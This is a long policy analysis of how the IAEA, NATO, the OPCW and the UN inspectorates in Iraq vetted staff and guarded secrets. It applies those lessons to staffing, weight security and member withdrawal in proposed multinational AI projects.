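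National vetting can still affect some staff indirectly. The IAEA's *Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) allow the director general to take people on secondment, and a government may vet its own officials before lending them. Experts who worked on nuclear weapons at home will have held a national clearance. The regulations do not make a clearance a condition of the job in either case.

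The United States went further in 1953, when President Harry Truman ordered loyalty checks on Americans who sought work at the United Nations or at any other international body that agreed to them. The World Health Organization (WHO) agreed, and apparently had no such arrangement with any other country. According to the text published by the Office of the Federal Register, derogatory information about an applicant led to a full FBI investigation, and the results went to a special loyalty board. The board's conclusion was only advisory, but the WHO would not proceed with an American's application until the check was complete.

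David Ozonoff, a public health expert, passed such a check in 1970 and refused another. Judge Breyer, writing for a federal appeals court in *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), held that the order's terms, as applied to these applicants, violated the constitutional protection of free speech, partly because they counted advocacy of revolution against a person. It is unclear whether the IAEA ever had a similar agreement with Washington. The check would have been of limited use to an international employer anyway, because it assessed loyalty to the United States government.

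### An oath and its penalties

Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, forbids staff to take instructions from outside the Agency or to disclose confidential information they learn in their work. It also commits member states to respect the international character of the staff's duties, according to the English text in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974).

Under the 1975 staff regulations, each recruit swears to act only in the Agency's interests. Staff may keep their national sentiments and political convictions, and may vote, but may not otherwise take part in politics. They need the director general's approval to accept a gift, payment or honour from a government. Their duty of secrecy continues after they leave.

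The oath sets out what the Agency expects of staff, but someone already working for a government would swear it too. It is more useful after a breach, as grounds for dismissal. The director general can dismiss staff whose conduct falls short of the Statute's standard of integrity, or who deliberately hid facts at recruitment that would have ruled them out. A special advisory board must consider either charge first.

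The Agency has no court or prison. Its staff are subject to the law of the country where they work, but some have immunity, which the director general can waive. After a waiver, Austria could prosecute a leaker who was still in Vienna, but could do little about one who had already gone home.

The Agency also deliberately limits how long professional staff serve, normally to seven years. Its recruitment page describes their return home as a benefit to member states, which get back nationals with new expertise. Any government can therefore expect to employ former inspectors who know how the Agency works.

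### Collecting less and sharing it with fewer people

The Agency's agreements with inspected states limit what it may collect. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharib Abadi, quoted many of the clauses in a letter printed in the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Under Iran's safeguards agreement, the Agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If Iran considers a facility's design particularly sensitive, inspectors must be willing to study the drawings in Iran, without taking copies to Vienna. An additional protocol gives inspectors wider access but lets Iran ask for "managed access", which protects sensitive information during a visit, for example by covering equipment.

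Within the Agency, staff may receive safeguards information only if they need it for their duties. Under an older set of rules reprinted in IAEA (2026), a compilation of safeguards texts, the director general decides which colleagues may receive confidential information an inspector has learned. This decision does not rest on a security clearance. In 1997 the Agency's 35-state Board of Governors endorsed a fuller regime for confidential safeguards information. The additional protocol requires this regime to cover the handling of information, conditions of employment and procedures for breaches.

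Gerry Hadden, an American radio reporter, saw some of these controls when he visited a training course for 18 new inspectors. He could not go beyond the lift lobby on any floor without a special badge, and the press officers' badges did not give access to the director general's floor or the training area. The Agency would not let him use the inspectors' names or photograph their faces.

Governments also limit what the Agency can do with the intelligence they give it. In 2008 the Agency reported that it had received much of its information about alleged Iranian weapons research only in electronic form, and was not authorised to give Iran copies. NATO's members kept similar control over their documents when they stopped sending papers to Portugal.

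Iran has complained for two decades that these protections fail. In his 2021 letter, Gharib Abadi repeated a 2005 protest that the director general's reports, which were restricted to Board members, always reached the Western press before the Board met. He also objected to the amount of detail in the reports, and the 2005 protest had mentioned the threat of armed attack on nuclear sites. *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), from Iran's state news agency IRNA, reports the more serious claim that leaked information helped saboteurs.

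Iran has an interest in blaming the Agency, which found in 2003 that the country had not declared some of its nuclear material and activities. Iran's complaint about the reports is plausible, but it is not evidence against the staff. Once a report had gone to 35 governments, any of their delegations could have passed it to a journalist, and stricter vetting of staff in Vienna would not have prevented that.

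### Letting a state refuse an inspector

NATO relies on the home state's judgment of whether a person can be trusted, while the IAEA asks for the consent of the state it is about to inspect. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the director general sends that state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to accept or refuse. If the state refuses, or later objects to someone it has accepted, the Agency must propose somebody else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can take the matter to the Board.

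Rival states can accept the same inspectorate because each may reject individual inspectors. A government that fears an inspector is a spy can do so without proving its suspicion or showing anyone its files. The Agency doesn't have to decide whether the government is right, because it can send another inspector.

Iran has used the rule to punish as well as to protect itself. In January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, it barred 38 inspectors. In June 2010 it barred two more, accusing them of false reporting, but the Agency stood by their work. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several others after Western governments criticised it at the Board. Rafael Grossi, the director general, said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it, including experts on uranium enrichment. He acknowledged that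 the safeguards agreement formally permitted this.

Each of Iran's refusals was lawful, but together they left the Agency with less of the knowledge it needed to detect cheating. Iran did not have to explain any of them, so the problem was visible only in the pattern, as with Turkey's recalls from NATO. By the time the pattern was clear, the experienced people had left.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which inspects chemical sites, extends the idea to office staff. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (acts.co.za) requires the organization to notify a country at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and each job description specifies how much confidential information the post requires.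 The organization, not the employee's home state, grants permission to see this information, which the convention calls a "clearance".

### Weapon designs for people who already know them

Inspectors sometimes find information, such as a nuclear weapon design, that would be unsafe to share even if staff passed a reference check and the inspected state consented. A design is useful to any government that lacks one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to help other states acquire nuclear weapons, and forbids its other members to seek such help. An Egyptian or Brazilian inspector would therefore be the wrong person to read a design, however honest.

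The IAEA has limited what its staff can see by giving weapons-related work to experts from states that already have nuclear weapons. According to the Agency's history of its safeguards (IAEA 2007), Iraq ran a secret weapons programme until 1991 around a site where the Agency was routinely inspecting declared material. After the Gulf War, the Agency set up a special team for Iraq and used weapons specialists from the nuclear-weapon states to interpret what it found. It did the same in South Africa, which had dismantled its bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed them in 1993.

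The clearest example is Libya, which gave up its weapons programme at the end of 2003. It had bought warhead drawings through A. Q. Khan's network. Agency staff from nuclear-weapon states examined the drawings, which left Libya for the United States under Agency seal in January 2004. The Agency therefore did not have to keep them in Vienna and protect them for decades.

Here nationality takes the place of a clearance. An American or French expert could still be dishonest, but the damage would be limited because his government would learn little about bombs that it did not already know. The rule also divides the staff by nationality. The Agency has to rely on a few experts whose governments may have strong views about the country under inspection, and colleagues from other states cannot easily check their conclusions.

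### Information barriers

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, which sought a way for inspectors to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning secret information. The two governments were considering placing this plutonium under Agency inspection, but the shape, mass and exact composition of the pieces were secret, and the inspectors would include people from countries without nuclear weapons.

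The usual measurements reveal too much. Plutonium gives off gamma rays whose energies show the proportions of its isotopes (forms of the element with different atomic weights). It also gives off neutrons, mostly from plutonium-240, and an inspector can calculate the mass by combining a neutron count with the isotope proportions. An ordinary instrument would show all of this on a screen.

An information barrier puts the detectors and a computer inside a sealed enclosure that shows only the answers to agreed questions, usually as red or green lights. One question was whether the container held weapon-grade plutonium, with no more than one part of plutonium-240 to ten parts of plutonium-239. Another was whether the mass exceeded an agreed minimum.

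Suppose a container holds 4 kilograms of plutonium with a ratio of 0.06, and the agreed limits are a minimum mass of 2 kilograms and a maximum ratio of 0.1. The computer checks both figures against the limits, and both lights turn green. The inspector learns that the container meets the limits but cannot tell the actual figures, because a container with 3 kilograms and a ratio of 0.08 would give the same result.

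The owner and the inspector still have to trust the box. The owner worries that it might store or transmit the readings, and the inspector worries that it might show green whatever the container holds, so each would like to be the last to examine it before use. The engineers partly solved this by giving the equipment two modes. It displayed its full readings for a non-secret plutonium sample, which let inspectors check them against known values, and only the lights for a secret object. A dishonest builder could still try to make it behave differently in the second mode.

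American scientists demonstrated equipment of this kind at Los Alamos in 2000. The three parties had done much of the technical and legal groundwork when they ended the initiative in 2002, but neither government placed its weapon plutonium under the arrangement. The initiative showed that rivals could agree on what a device should reveal, but did not test whether they would rely on one for years with real weapon material inside.

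### Two inspection bodies in Iraq

In April 1991 the Security Council created a separate inspectorate, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It needed experts quickly, so member governments lent them and usually kept paying their salaries. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane. Because Iraq hid weapons and documents, the commission came to depend on intelligence from a few governments. From the mid-1990s its teams also secretly listened to Iraqi communications to learn how the concealment worked.

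In January 1999 American newspapers, citing officials, reported that the United States had used the commission as cover for spying on Iraq. In March *The Washington Post* reported that for about three years American intelligence had used equipment installed for the inspections to intercept Iraqi military communications, without the commission's knowledge. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of espionage. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country, and Iraq did not allow UN inspectors back until November 2002.

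A US clearance would not have exposed this problem, just as a Hungarian clearance would not have exposed the intelligence officer Hungary lent to an EU security department. In Iraq, the US government could even argue that it was serving the mission, since it wanted to find the same weapons. But information that can locate a hidden missile can also help choose bombing targets, and the commission had not agreed to that use.

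Security Council resolution 1284 of December 1999 replaced the commission with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The resolution made UNMOVIC's staff subject to the articles of the UN Charter that forbid UN officials to take instructions from governments. UNMOVIC paid its own staff with money from Iraqi oil sales. Its head, Hans Blix, who had led the IAEA until 1997, welcomed intelligence from governments but would not trade inspection results for it.

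| | UNSCOM, 1991–1999 | UNMOVIC, from 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Mostly lent by governments | Employed by the United Nations |
| Pay | Usually from the lending government | From UN funds |
| Intelligence | Close exchange with a few governments | From governments to the inspectors only |
| Main weakness | Governments could use the mission for their own ends | The United Nations had to judge recruits itself |

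The change removed a government's most direct hold over an inspector, the power to pay and recall him, but it did not show whether a recruit had a secret employer. In November 2002, after *The Washington Post* reported on an American inspector's background, UN officials acknowledged that they had not run a background check on him. The new system was also tested only briefly, because the inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months before the March 2003 invasion. No comparable spying scandal came to light in that time, but the earlier one had taken years to emerge.

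### Advice the Agency cannot follow itself

The IAEA advises governments to investigate nuclear workers far more thoroughly than it seems to investigate its own recruits. Its draft guide for governments and nuclear site operators, *Establishment and Implementation of a Trustworthiness Programme in Nuclear Security* (2023), describes how to judge whether someone can safely have access to nuclear material or sensitive information. The process includes checks before and during employment, and extra checks after a traumatic event or a worrying change in behaviour.

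| Step | Draft guide for governments and operators | Agency's published practice for recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Past conduct | Gather and verify information, which may include criminal records | Qualifications, employment history, references and possible background checks |
| Repeat checks | At intervals that depend on the risk | None mentioned on the recruitment page |
| Aftercare | Managers and colleagues watch for and report unusual behaviour | Rules of conduct and secrecy |
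| Doubts about a person | Suspend or revoke access while looking into them | Dismissal on stated grounds |
| Refusal | Appeal, where national law permits | No national finding to appeal |

The two columns cover different people. The guide concerns workers who could steal plutonium or sabotage a reactor, while most Agency employees never handle either. The Agency may also make checks it does not publicize, but a gap would remain, because the draft leaves the collection of personal information to national law and the Agency can't order the police in any of more than 125 countries to open their records.

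Some of the draft's advice needs no police powers. An international employer could reassess staff regularly, ask colleagues to report worrying changes, and suspend access while it investigates. When someone leaves, it could cut off their access at once and change passwords and encryption keys. These measures guard against people who become dangerous after they join, and they would work whatever the home state was doing.

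### An organization that holds the secrets itself

The IAEA can manage with light checks on its staff because the inspected state keeps the most dangerous information. A joint AI project would create the model weights and store them on its own computers, so it could not protect them by asking for as little information as possible. The engineers who train the model or repair the system that stores it would need wide access, and need-to-know rules would restrict them as little as they restricted Klaus Fuchs.

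The information barrier could still help with everyone else. Many people on such a project would need to use the model or check a fact about it, but would not need a copy of the weights. A sealed system could run the model for them, or confirm to a member government that the stored weights matched an agreed fingerprint, without revealing them. Only the people who built and maintained the system would then need the strictest vetting. They would be in the same position as the box's builder in the Trilateral Initiative, and staff from several member states would have to examine their work.

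The rule on weapon designs is harder to transfer because it depends on some states already having the secret. A member that brought an existing model to the project could insist that only its own nationals handle the weights, but its partners would be paying for a model that none of their people could examine. A French weapons expert was safe in Libya because France already had nuclear weapons. If the members had built the model together, none of them would already have had it, so no nationality would be safe in that way.

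A right to object to individuals would carry over more easily, and it would give each member some protection against a colleague whom only one government had cleared. It would also give a hostile member a lawful way to remove the people most likely to catch it. The IAEA loses time and expertise when Iran rejects an inspector, but it can usually send another. A project where only a few people understood the security system might have no replacement, so it would need to limit the number of objections or let the other members overrule them.

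If the project employed its staff directly, as the UN does, governments could no longer pay or recall them. The project would then have to find out for itself whether a recruit still took instructions from someone in their home country, something UNMOVIC had little means of doing.

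## What proposals for a joint AI project say about staff and departing members

Researchers and former officials have proposed several ways for states to work together on advanced AI, but they have written very little about staff. Of the four most detailed proposals, only one names an authority that would vet staff, and none seems to have a procedure for staff who are nationals of a departing member. The proposals cover money, computing power and votes in far more detail. Staff rules usually come late in the design of an organization, but a joint AI project would need them early, because an employee could carry off more than a NATO officer or an IAEA inspector could.

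### What a hostile insider could take

The first target would be the model weights. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says a large model's files are terabytes in size and describes copying them as trivial for someone with unrestricted access. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner might not notice that anything was taken.

The other target is the knowledge of how to train a model, including how to prepare data, the order of the training steps and which experiments failed. Companies mostly protect this knowledge as trade secrets rather than patents, which would disclose it, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led plan for middle powers. A researcher who leaves still remembers it. A contract can forbid its use, but only a court with jurisdiction over the researcher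 can enforce the contract. The methods probably lose value within a few years as the field advances, but until then they would help another state build and improve its own models.

A joint AI project could not make stolen model weights stop working, whereas NATO can rewrite a defence plan or change a cipher once it knows that an enemy has it. Inspection data mostly describe one country's sites, so a leak mainly harms that country. The papers Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union are a closer comparison, but the Soviet Union still had to build the plants and the bomb, while a thief with the weights needs only enough chips to run them.

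Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%. A small member that turned hostile would probably have few chips, so it might gain more from giving a stolen model to a larger power than from running it.

Vetting staff would not stop every theft, because outsiders can train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with an OpenAI model. Sella Nevo, who led a study of weight security at the research organization RAND, told AI Frontiers that nobody had a reliable way to prevent such extraction from a model connected to the internet.

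### Who would employ the staff and who would clear them

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) described a joint project called the "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that might buy access to technology from leading developers or pay them to create it. In later proposals, companies would also do much of the work. The table compares the four most detailed proposals.

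| Proposal | Employer | Who clears the staff | Where the work is done | If a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield: US-led allied partnership | Mostly partner companies | US national security agencies | The United States | Allies may withdraw |
| Forethought: "Intelsat for AGI" | Contracted companies | Not stated | Half the computing power in the US, half in other founding members | No clause |
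| Abecassis and colleagues: middle-power partnership | Not stated | Not stated | A few core sites | No terms |
| Zelikow and colleagues: coalition to assess threats | Companies and government institutes | Left to governments | Several countries | No terms |

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, gives the fullest account of staff in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He proposes that the United States and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and Canada pay for a shared computing centre and train models there with private companies. He compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter, a military aircraft that one lead contractor developed with subcontractors from the participating countries.

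Belfield would put the computing centre in the United States and have American agencies run its personnel security. An American office, rather than a Dutch one as at NATO, would decide whether a Dutch engineer could work on the model. It would need Dutch police and intelligence records to decide well, and Belfield's discussion of security does not cover how it would get them. He says Fuchs "haunts" American worries about allies, and points out that several of the other atomic spies were Americans. His plan would at least have the United States make its own check on foreign staff, which it did not do for Fuchs.

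Many American government sites require citizenship, or even birth in the country, and exclude people with close friends or relatives in hostile states. Belfield expects such rules, together with intrusive vetting and limits on travel, to severely affect recruitment, retention and the speed of research. He adds that an American company may not turn away non-citizens on its own initiative, so the government would have to order it to do so.

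The research group Forethought proposed a different structure in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would be modeled on Intelsat, which states created to run communications satellites together. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AGI.

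The draft treaty in Forethought's note requires that even a state-level cyberattack be unable to steal the models, but it has no clause on employees or vetting. The note comes closest to the subject in its list of threats allies could use to get the United States to negotiate, which includes banning their citizens from working on American AI projects. An ally that could impose such a ban could probably also recall citizens already working on a project, much as Turkey recalled officers from NATO posts in 2016. The note says that it is a work in progress and that many of its details are probably wrong.

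Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers, meaning countries with real AI talent but too little computing power to compete alone, to build models together without the United States or China. Public AI (2025) promotes a similar plan, an "Airbus for AI". The Oxford-led memo proposes to "call home" leading researchers with good salaries, important work and an appeal to serve both their homelands and humanity. The appeal may well recruit people, but Hungarian intelligence officers in Brussels used the same attachment to a homeland when they approached Commission staff as fellow Hungarians. The memo examines at length how a foreign owner of data centres could spy on the project or cut it off, but not how a member government could do so through its own nationals.

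*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), from a team led by the American historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow, proposes a narrower task for a coalition than building AGI. The coalition would study what enemies could do with the most advanced models and develop defences, which could require it to train models designed to do harm. Losing such models would be about as dangerous as losing anything a joint AGI project made.

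Zelikow and colleagues would start with the British and American government institutes that test AI models, and would not automatically include the other three members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They observe that "top talent is multinational" and that enough workers must believe the mission protects many countries, not just one. They write only that companies will have to discuss immigration law and the scope of security restrictions on staff with governments. They also warn that American national security practices, including arms export rules, are bound to obstruct a multinational effort.

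*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) uses laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens as a guide to operating rules and decision-making, and also discusses how to prevent leaks of model parameters. The comparison is more useful for preventing accidents than theft by a member state. A pathogen laboratory is in one country, whose government can vet the staff and prosecute them, whereas a joint project would also employ people who could return home to another government's jurisdiction.

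Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two rivals back a single laboratory. Each would know from the first day that the other might be working against it. Neither government would put much trust in the other's clearances, so the laboratory would need controls that do not depend on trusting a staff member's home state.

### When a member leaves

Belfield treats the right to leave as a safeguard. He expects Washington to make the final decisions, but thinks it would have to keep most allies broadly content because they could withdraw. This restrains the United States, but a departing ally would take home its engineers and what they know, and might also have the model itself. Belfield describes two ways to share the results. The project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each member country, where international inspectors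 would watch for copying, or it could keep the weights and let members use the model over a network. Only network access would let the project cut off a departing member at once.

Forethought's safeguards address the opposite danger, that the United States would seize the project after creating AGI. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and divide the key among the founding members, so that two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the weights. If there were nine founders and one turned hostile, it could not unlock the weights alone, and the other eight could still provide the six parts needed. But the data centres must have the weights in usable form while the model runs, so dividing the key does little to protect them from the engineers there.

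The leaders of all nine founders would also have access to "kill switches" that shut down the data centres, so a founder that turned hostile could stop the work or threaten to. The draft treaty does not provide for taking this access away.

It would also be hard to win a vote to enforce the treaty against such a member. The draft requires two-thirds of the votes, which members hold in proportion to their equity. The United States would have 52% of the equity and the other eight founders a combined 15%, for a total of 67%. If the two-thirds applied to all equity, the founders would barely reach it together, and would probably need votes from states that joined later to act against one of their own.

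The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the most concrete rules on leaving. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that year, remove its large clusters of AI chips under international supervision so that it could not build a dangerous system afterwards. The paper also notes that the UN Security Council sanctioned North Korea in 2006 for a nuclear test, although the country had already left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

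These rules suit a treaty that limits hardware, because inspectors can count and remove chips. A year's notice would be riskier for a project that builds AI, because the departing state's nationals could keep working alongside everyone else during that year. The project would probably have to end their access on the day the notice arrived, and they would still keep what they had learned.

After their wartime atomic partnership, the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the bomb, as Belfield notes. By then the British scientists had gone home from Los Alamos with what they had learned there, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. Britain was still an ally, so the new nuclear power was a friendly one.

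### Steps by governments since mid-2026

The closest thing to an actual joint project is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, a consortium of states will own a non-profit laboratory, which will recruit its own researchers and choose its projects. The researchers would therefore work for the laboratory rather than their governments, just as UNMOVIC's inspectors worked for the United Nations. Two companies, the American chip maker AMD and Germany's Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. Any engineers AMD sends will answer to an employer outside the consortium. Other states may join.

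Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab will work on frontier models and is expected to begin operating in the second quarter of 2027. The seven governments are considering 100 million GPU hours a year, which is modest for frontier models. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, or roughly half the number in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer.

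The founders also want open science. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that the laboratory will work on models of the physical world, new learning methods and AI for scientific discovery. Published results need no protection, so light checks on staff may be enough at first. But the founders have not decided whether the laboratory will publish its models and their weights. If the laboratory later keeps a model secret, it will need a way to vet the people it hired under the earlier, more open conditions.

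On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to protect the technology and supply chains behind AI and to set up working groups, including one on security, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Five of the signatories, the United States, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea, are on Forethought's list of founders. Others, such as Israel, Qatar, India and the United Arab Emirates, are outside the intelligence alliances that Belfield and Forethought build on, so a project that grew from this group could not rely as much on habits of sharing secrets.

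Some countries belong to both the American and Chinese camps. Kazakhstan's AI minister went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, the American-led group behind the declaration, and three weeks later went to Shanghai to make his country a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* quotes the US State Department's response that countries cannot be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in a competing vision. Kazakhstan has not betrayed anyone, but if it joined a project with the Americans, its clearances would come from a government with strong reasons to please both sides, and its partners might begin to trust them less long before any breach.

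In September, 22 political leaders asked UN members to consider a new institution that would set standards for the most advanced models and verify that developers meet them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The institution could copy some of the IAEA's methods because it would inspect models rather than build them, but its independent evaluators would need deep access to the models they tested. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build the technology as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

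### Where the leading researchers come from

AI Frontiers, citing the think tank MacroPolo, reported in April 2025 that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China by some counts. The count predates the article and covers roughly the top 20% of researchers. It assigns each researcher to the country of their first degree, which may differ from their country of citizenship. For example, someone who studied in Beijing may since have become Canadian.

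Abecassis and colleagues looked at the 100 most-cited researchers listed under "machine learning" on Google Scholar in October 2025. They found that 87 come from a country other than the United States and China, or currently work in one. The 87 can therefore include a Chinese-born professor in Toronto or a Russian-born engineer in California. A list of the most cited also favours senior scientists over the younger engineers who may know most about training the latest models. The figure supports the claim that talent is international, but it does not show how many of the 87 are citizens of a state that would join the project.

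If MacroPolo's proportion held for the 200 researchers a project most wanted to hire, about 100 would have studied in China in early adulthood. Chinese authorities hold many of the records from those years, and a Western government could hardly ask for them. Britain had the same difficulty with Fuchs, whose political record was in Germany. Many of these researchers would also have parents or siblings in China, whom its intelligence services could use to pressure them. A rule against hiring people with close relatives in hostile states would exclude these researchers however loyal they were, and some would go to competitors.

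Another difficulty is that a standard American background check can take months or even years, according to an article in AI Frontiers. The article says investigators probably could not complete one for many of the people a project would want. It also cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, saying that the FBI rigorously checked each of its nearly 129,000 workers, but the case of Fuchs shows that it did not rigorously check all of them.

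### How many people would need access

Nevo told AI Frontiers that most work in AI laboratories does not require direct access to the full weights of the best model, and that the strictest protection would apply only to small groups. After Edward Snowden copied its secrets in 2013, the US National Security Agency began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and monitoring its staff for unusual behaviour. Training methods are harder to confine than weights, because researchers need to discuss what works.

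AI systems that do research under human direction could reduce both groups. Zelikow and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that AI was already speeding up the development of hardware and software. If ten people directing AI systems could run experiments that once took fifty researchers, the project would have forty fewer people to vet. But each of the ten would see more of the project, so need-to-know rules would protect less, and there would be fewer colleagues to notice something odd. An insider could also tell the AI systems to collect material that he had no reason to open himself.

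*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends seven safety features for a project under the US government alone. They include limits on the authority of AI systems that do research, with a board to approve them. The limits are mainly meant to keep research from advancing faster than humans can control it, but they would also restrict what a hostile employee could make the systems do. The features also include protected channels for staff who report dangers, but not vetting.

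If AI systems find better training methods, more of that knowledge will sit in code and experiment logs and less in researchers' memories. The citizens of a departing member would then take less of it home, and the project can restrict access to the logs and record who opens them. But anyone who got past those restrictions could copy the logs, as they could model weights.

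## Four ways to vet the staff of a joint AI project

A joint AI project would have to decide who vets its staff before giving anyone access to the model weights. Each member could clear its own nationals, as NATO members do, or the host state could clear everyone. The project could also run its own vetting service, or it could require a national clearance and then make its own access decisions, monitor staff and keep the right to refuse people. The table compares the strongest version of each design, including the treaty clauses that would best address its weaknesses.

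| Design | Records within reach | Who can end a person's access | The day a member turns hostile | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member clears its own nationals | The home state's files, and other members' if they search them | Home state or project | The other members stop recognising its clearances, and its nationals lose access | Cheapest for the project, but as slow as the slowest member |
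| The host state clears everyone | The host's files, and other members' if they send them | Host state | Everyone keeps working, unless the host is the hostile member | One price and one queue |
| The project runs its own service | Interviews, references, public sources, and whatever applicants and members release | Project | The service re-checks people and can keep those it trusts | Moderate per person, slow to set up |
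| National clearance plus the project's own decision | The home state's verdict, and the project's own interviews and monitoring | Home state or project; for the hostile member's nationals, the project alone | The project cuts access to the weights and arranges new vetting | Highest per person, though the checks can overlap |

### Each member clears its own nationals

A government usually knows more about its own citizens than anyone else does, and it can prosecute them if they come home with stolen files. National vetting offices already exist, so the project could start hiring at once. In the strongest version, the treaty would set a minimum investigation for all members. Other states where a candidate had lived would send their search results to both the project and the home state, so that a corrupt official like Herman Simm could not hide a warning.

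The project would still depend on how well each government used its own files. Baxter (2026), in *Security screening mostly 'unimpeachable' but 'there are gaps'*, reported that Canada's public safety minister had confirmed that the Canadian intern arrested on spying charges in Belgium had a clearance. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, had granted it. In 2023, Canada's Public Service Commission found that the woman officials believe to be the suspect had committed fraud when she sought a job at the border agency, according to CityNews' *National security screening system can be strengthened, senior adviser to Carney says* (2026). No court has convicted her of spying, and the fraud finding does not show that she spied. But another part of the same government still cleared her despite that finding. An adviser to the prime minister has since proposed a government-wide registry of clearance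 information.

If a member turned hostile, the others could vote to stop recognising its clearances. That would protect the model weights, but the member's nationals who were still loyal to the project would lose their clearances and have no authority that could issue new ones.

### The host state clears everyone

Under Belfield's plan for an American-led partnership, one office would apply one standard, and the host country's courts could try anyone who stole from the project and was still in the country. The plan would work well if any member other than the host turned hostile, because no clearance would depend on that member's assurances. Loyal staff could stay, and colleagues could report concerns to a service that the hostile government did not control.

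The host would have trouble investigating people who grew up elsewhere. It would need their home states to open police and intelligence records, and a secretly hostile government could send a clean file. The other members would also be giving a foreign security service details of their best engineers' debts, marriages and friendships, which it could use to recruit informants. The host alone would have the power to remove staff, and it could use that power against any member's people, as Turkey and Poland did against their own officers.

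### The project runs its own service

The treaty would create an office with investigators from several member states. Applicants would agree to let the office see their bank, credit and employment records. Investigators would interview applicants and people who knew them. They would also ask each member state in which an applicant had lived to search its police and intelligence records and reply by a deadline. The office would then decide whether to grant the clearance. It would also keep the file, repeat the check every few years and hear appeals.

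One argument for such a service is equal treatment, which EU staff unions asked for in 1998. Another is that if a member state turned hostile, the service would already have the interview notes, references and financial records it had gathered while that government was co-operating, and could review them the same day. The service could also help the organization keep loyal staff whom their government wanted removed. In 2016 NATO's commander had no files of his own to check Turkey's accusations against. With such files, NATO could not have stopped Turkey from recalling seconded officers, but it could have kept staff it employed directly.

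The main objection is that the service would lack the most important records. It would be fairly good at finding debts and false CVs but poor at finding a meeting with a foreign intelligence officer, which only another intelligence service is likely to have noticed. Members would be reluctant to share reports of such meetings, but they might agree to answer "nothing known" or "we object" without giving reasons. Those answers would be useful, but they would reveal only about as much as a national clearance does now, and a hostile member would always answer "nothing known".

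The files would also attract spies. Legis1's *Pentagon's $4.6 Billion Background Check System Still Broken, Congress Told* mentions a 2015 breach that compromised more than 21 million records in the American vetting system. A joint project would hold far fewer files, but all of them would be on people with access to advanced AI. A spy inside the office could learn their weaknesses and approve accomplices. The service could split up each file so that no investigator saw all of it, and bar investigators from deciding their compatriots' cases. It could also destroy the most intimate material after each decision, though it would then have less to review when a member turned hostile.

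The service would also have weak legal powers, with no authority to search a home or compel a bank to answer questions. Its investigators would themselves need vetting, presumably by their home states.

Most of these objections to a project vetting service apply to the first check on a recruit, when governments have better records than any international office could collect. The service's advantages appear later, when a government stops being a reliable source. It would therefore be more useful as an addition to national clearances than as a replacement.

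### A national clearance and the project's own decision

A joint AI project could go further than the European Commission, which can be stricter than the home state but not more lenient. The project would interview each recruit and keep its own file. Concerns about a staff member would go to its security office, which would decide whether to tell the home state. Normally, the project would suspend anyone whose clearance the home state withdrew, because the state might know something the project didn't. Once the other members had declared a state hostile, its withdrawals would no longer bind the project. Another member could then vet the person, or the project could allow limited access based on its own evidence.

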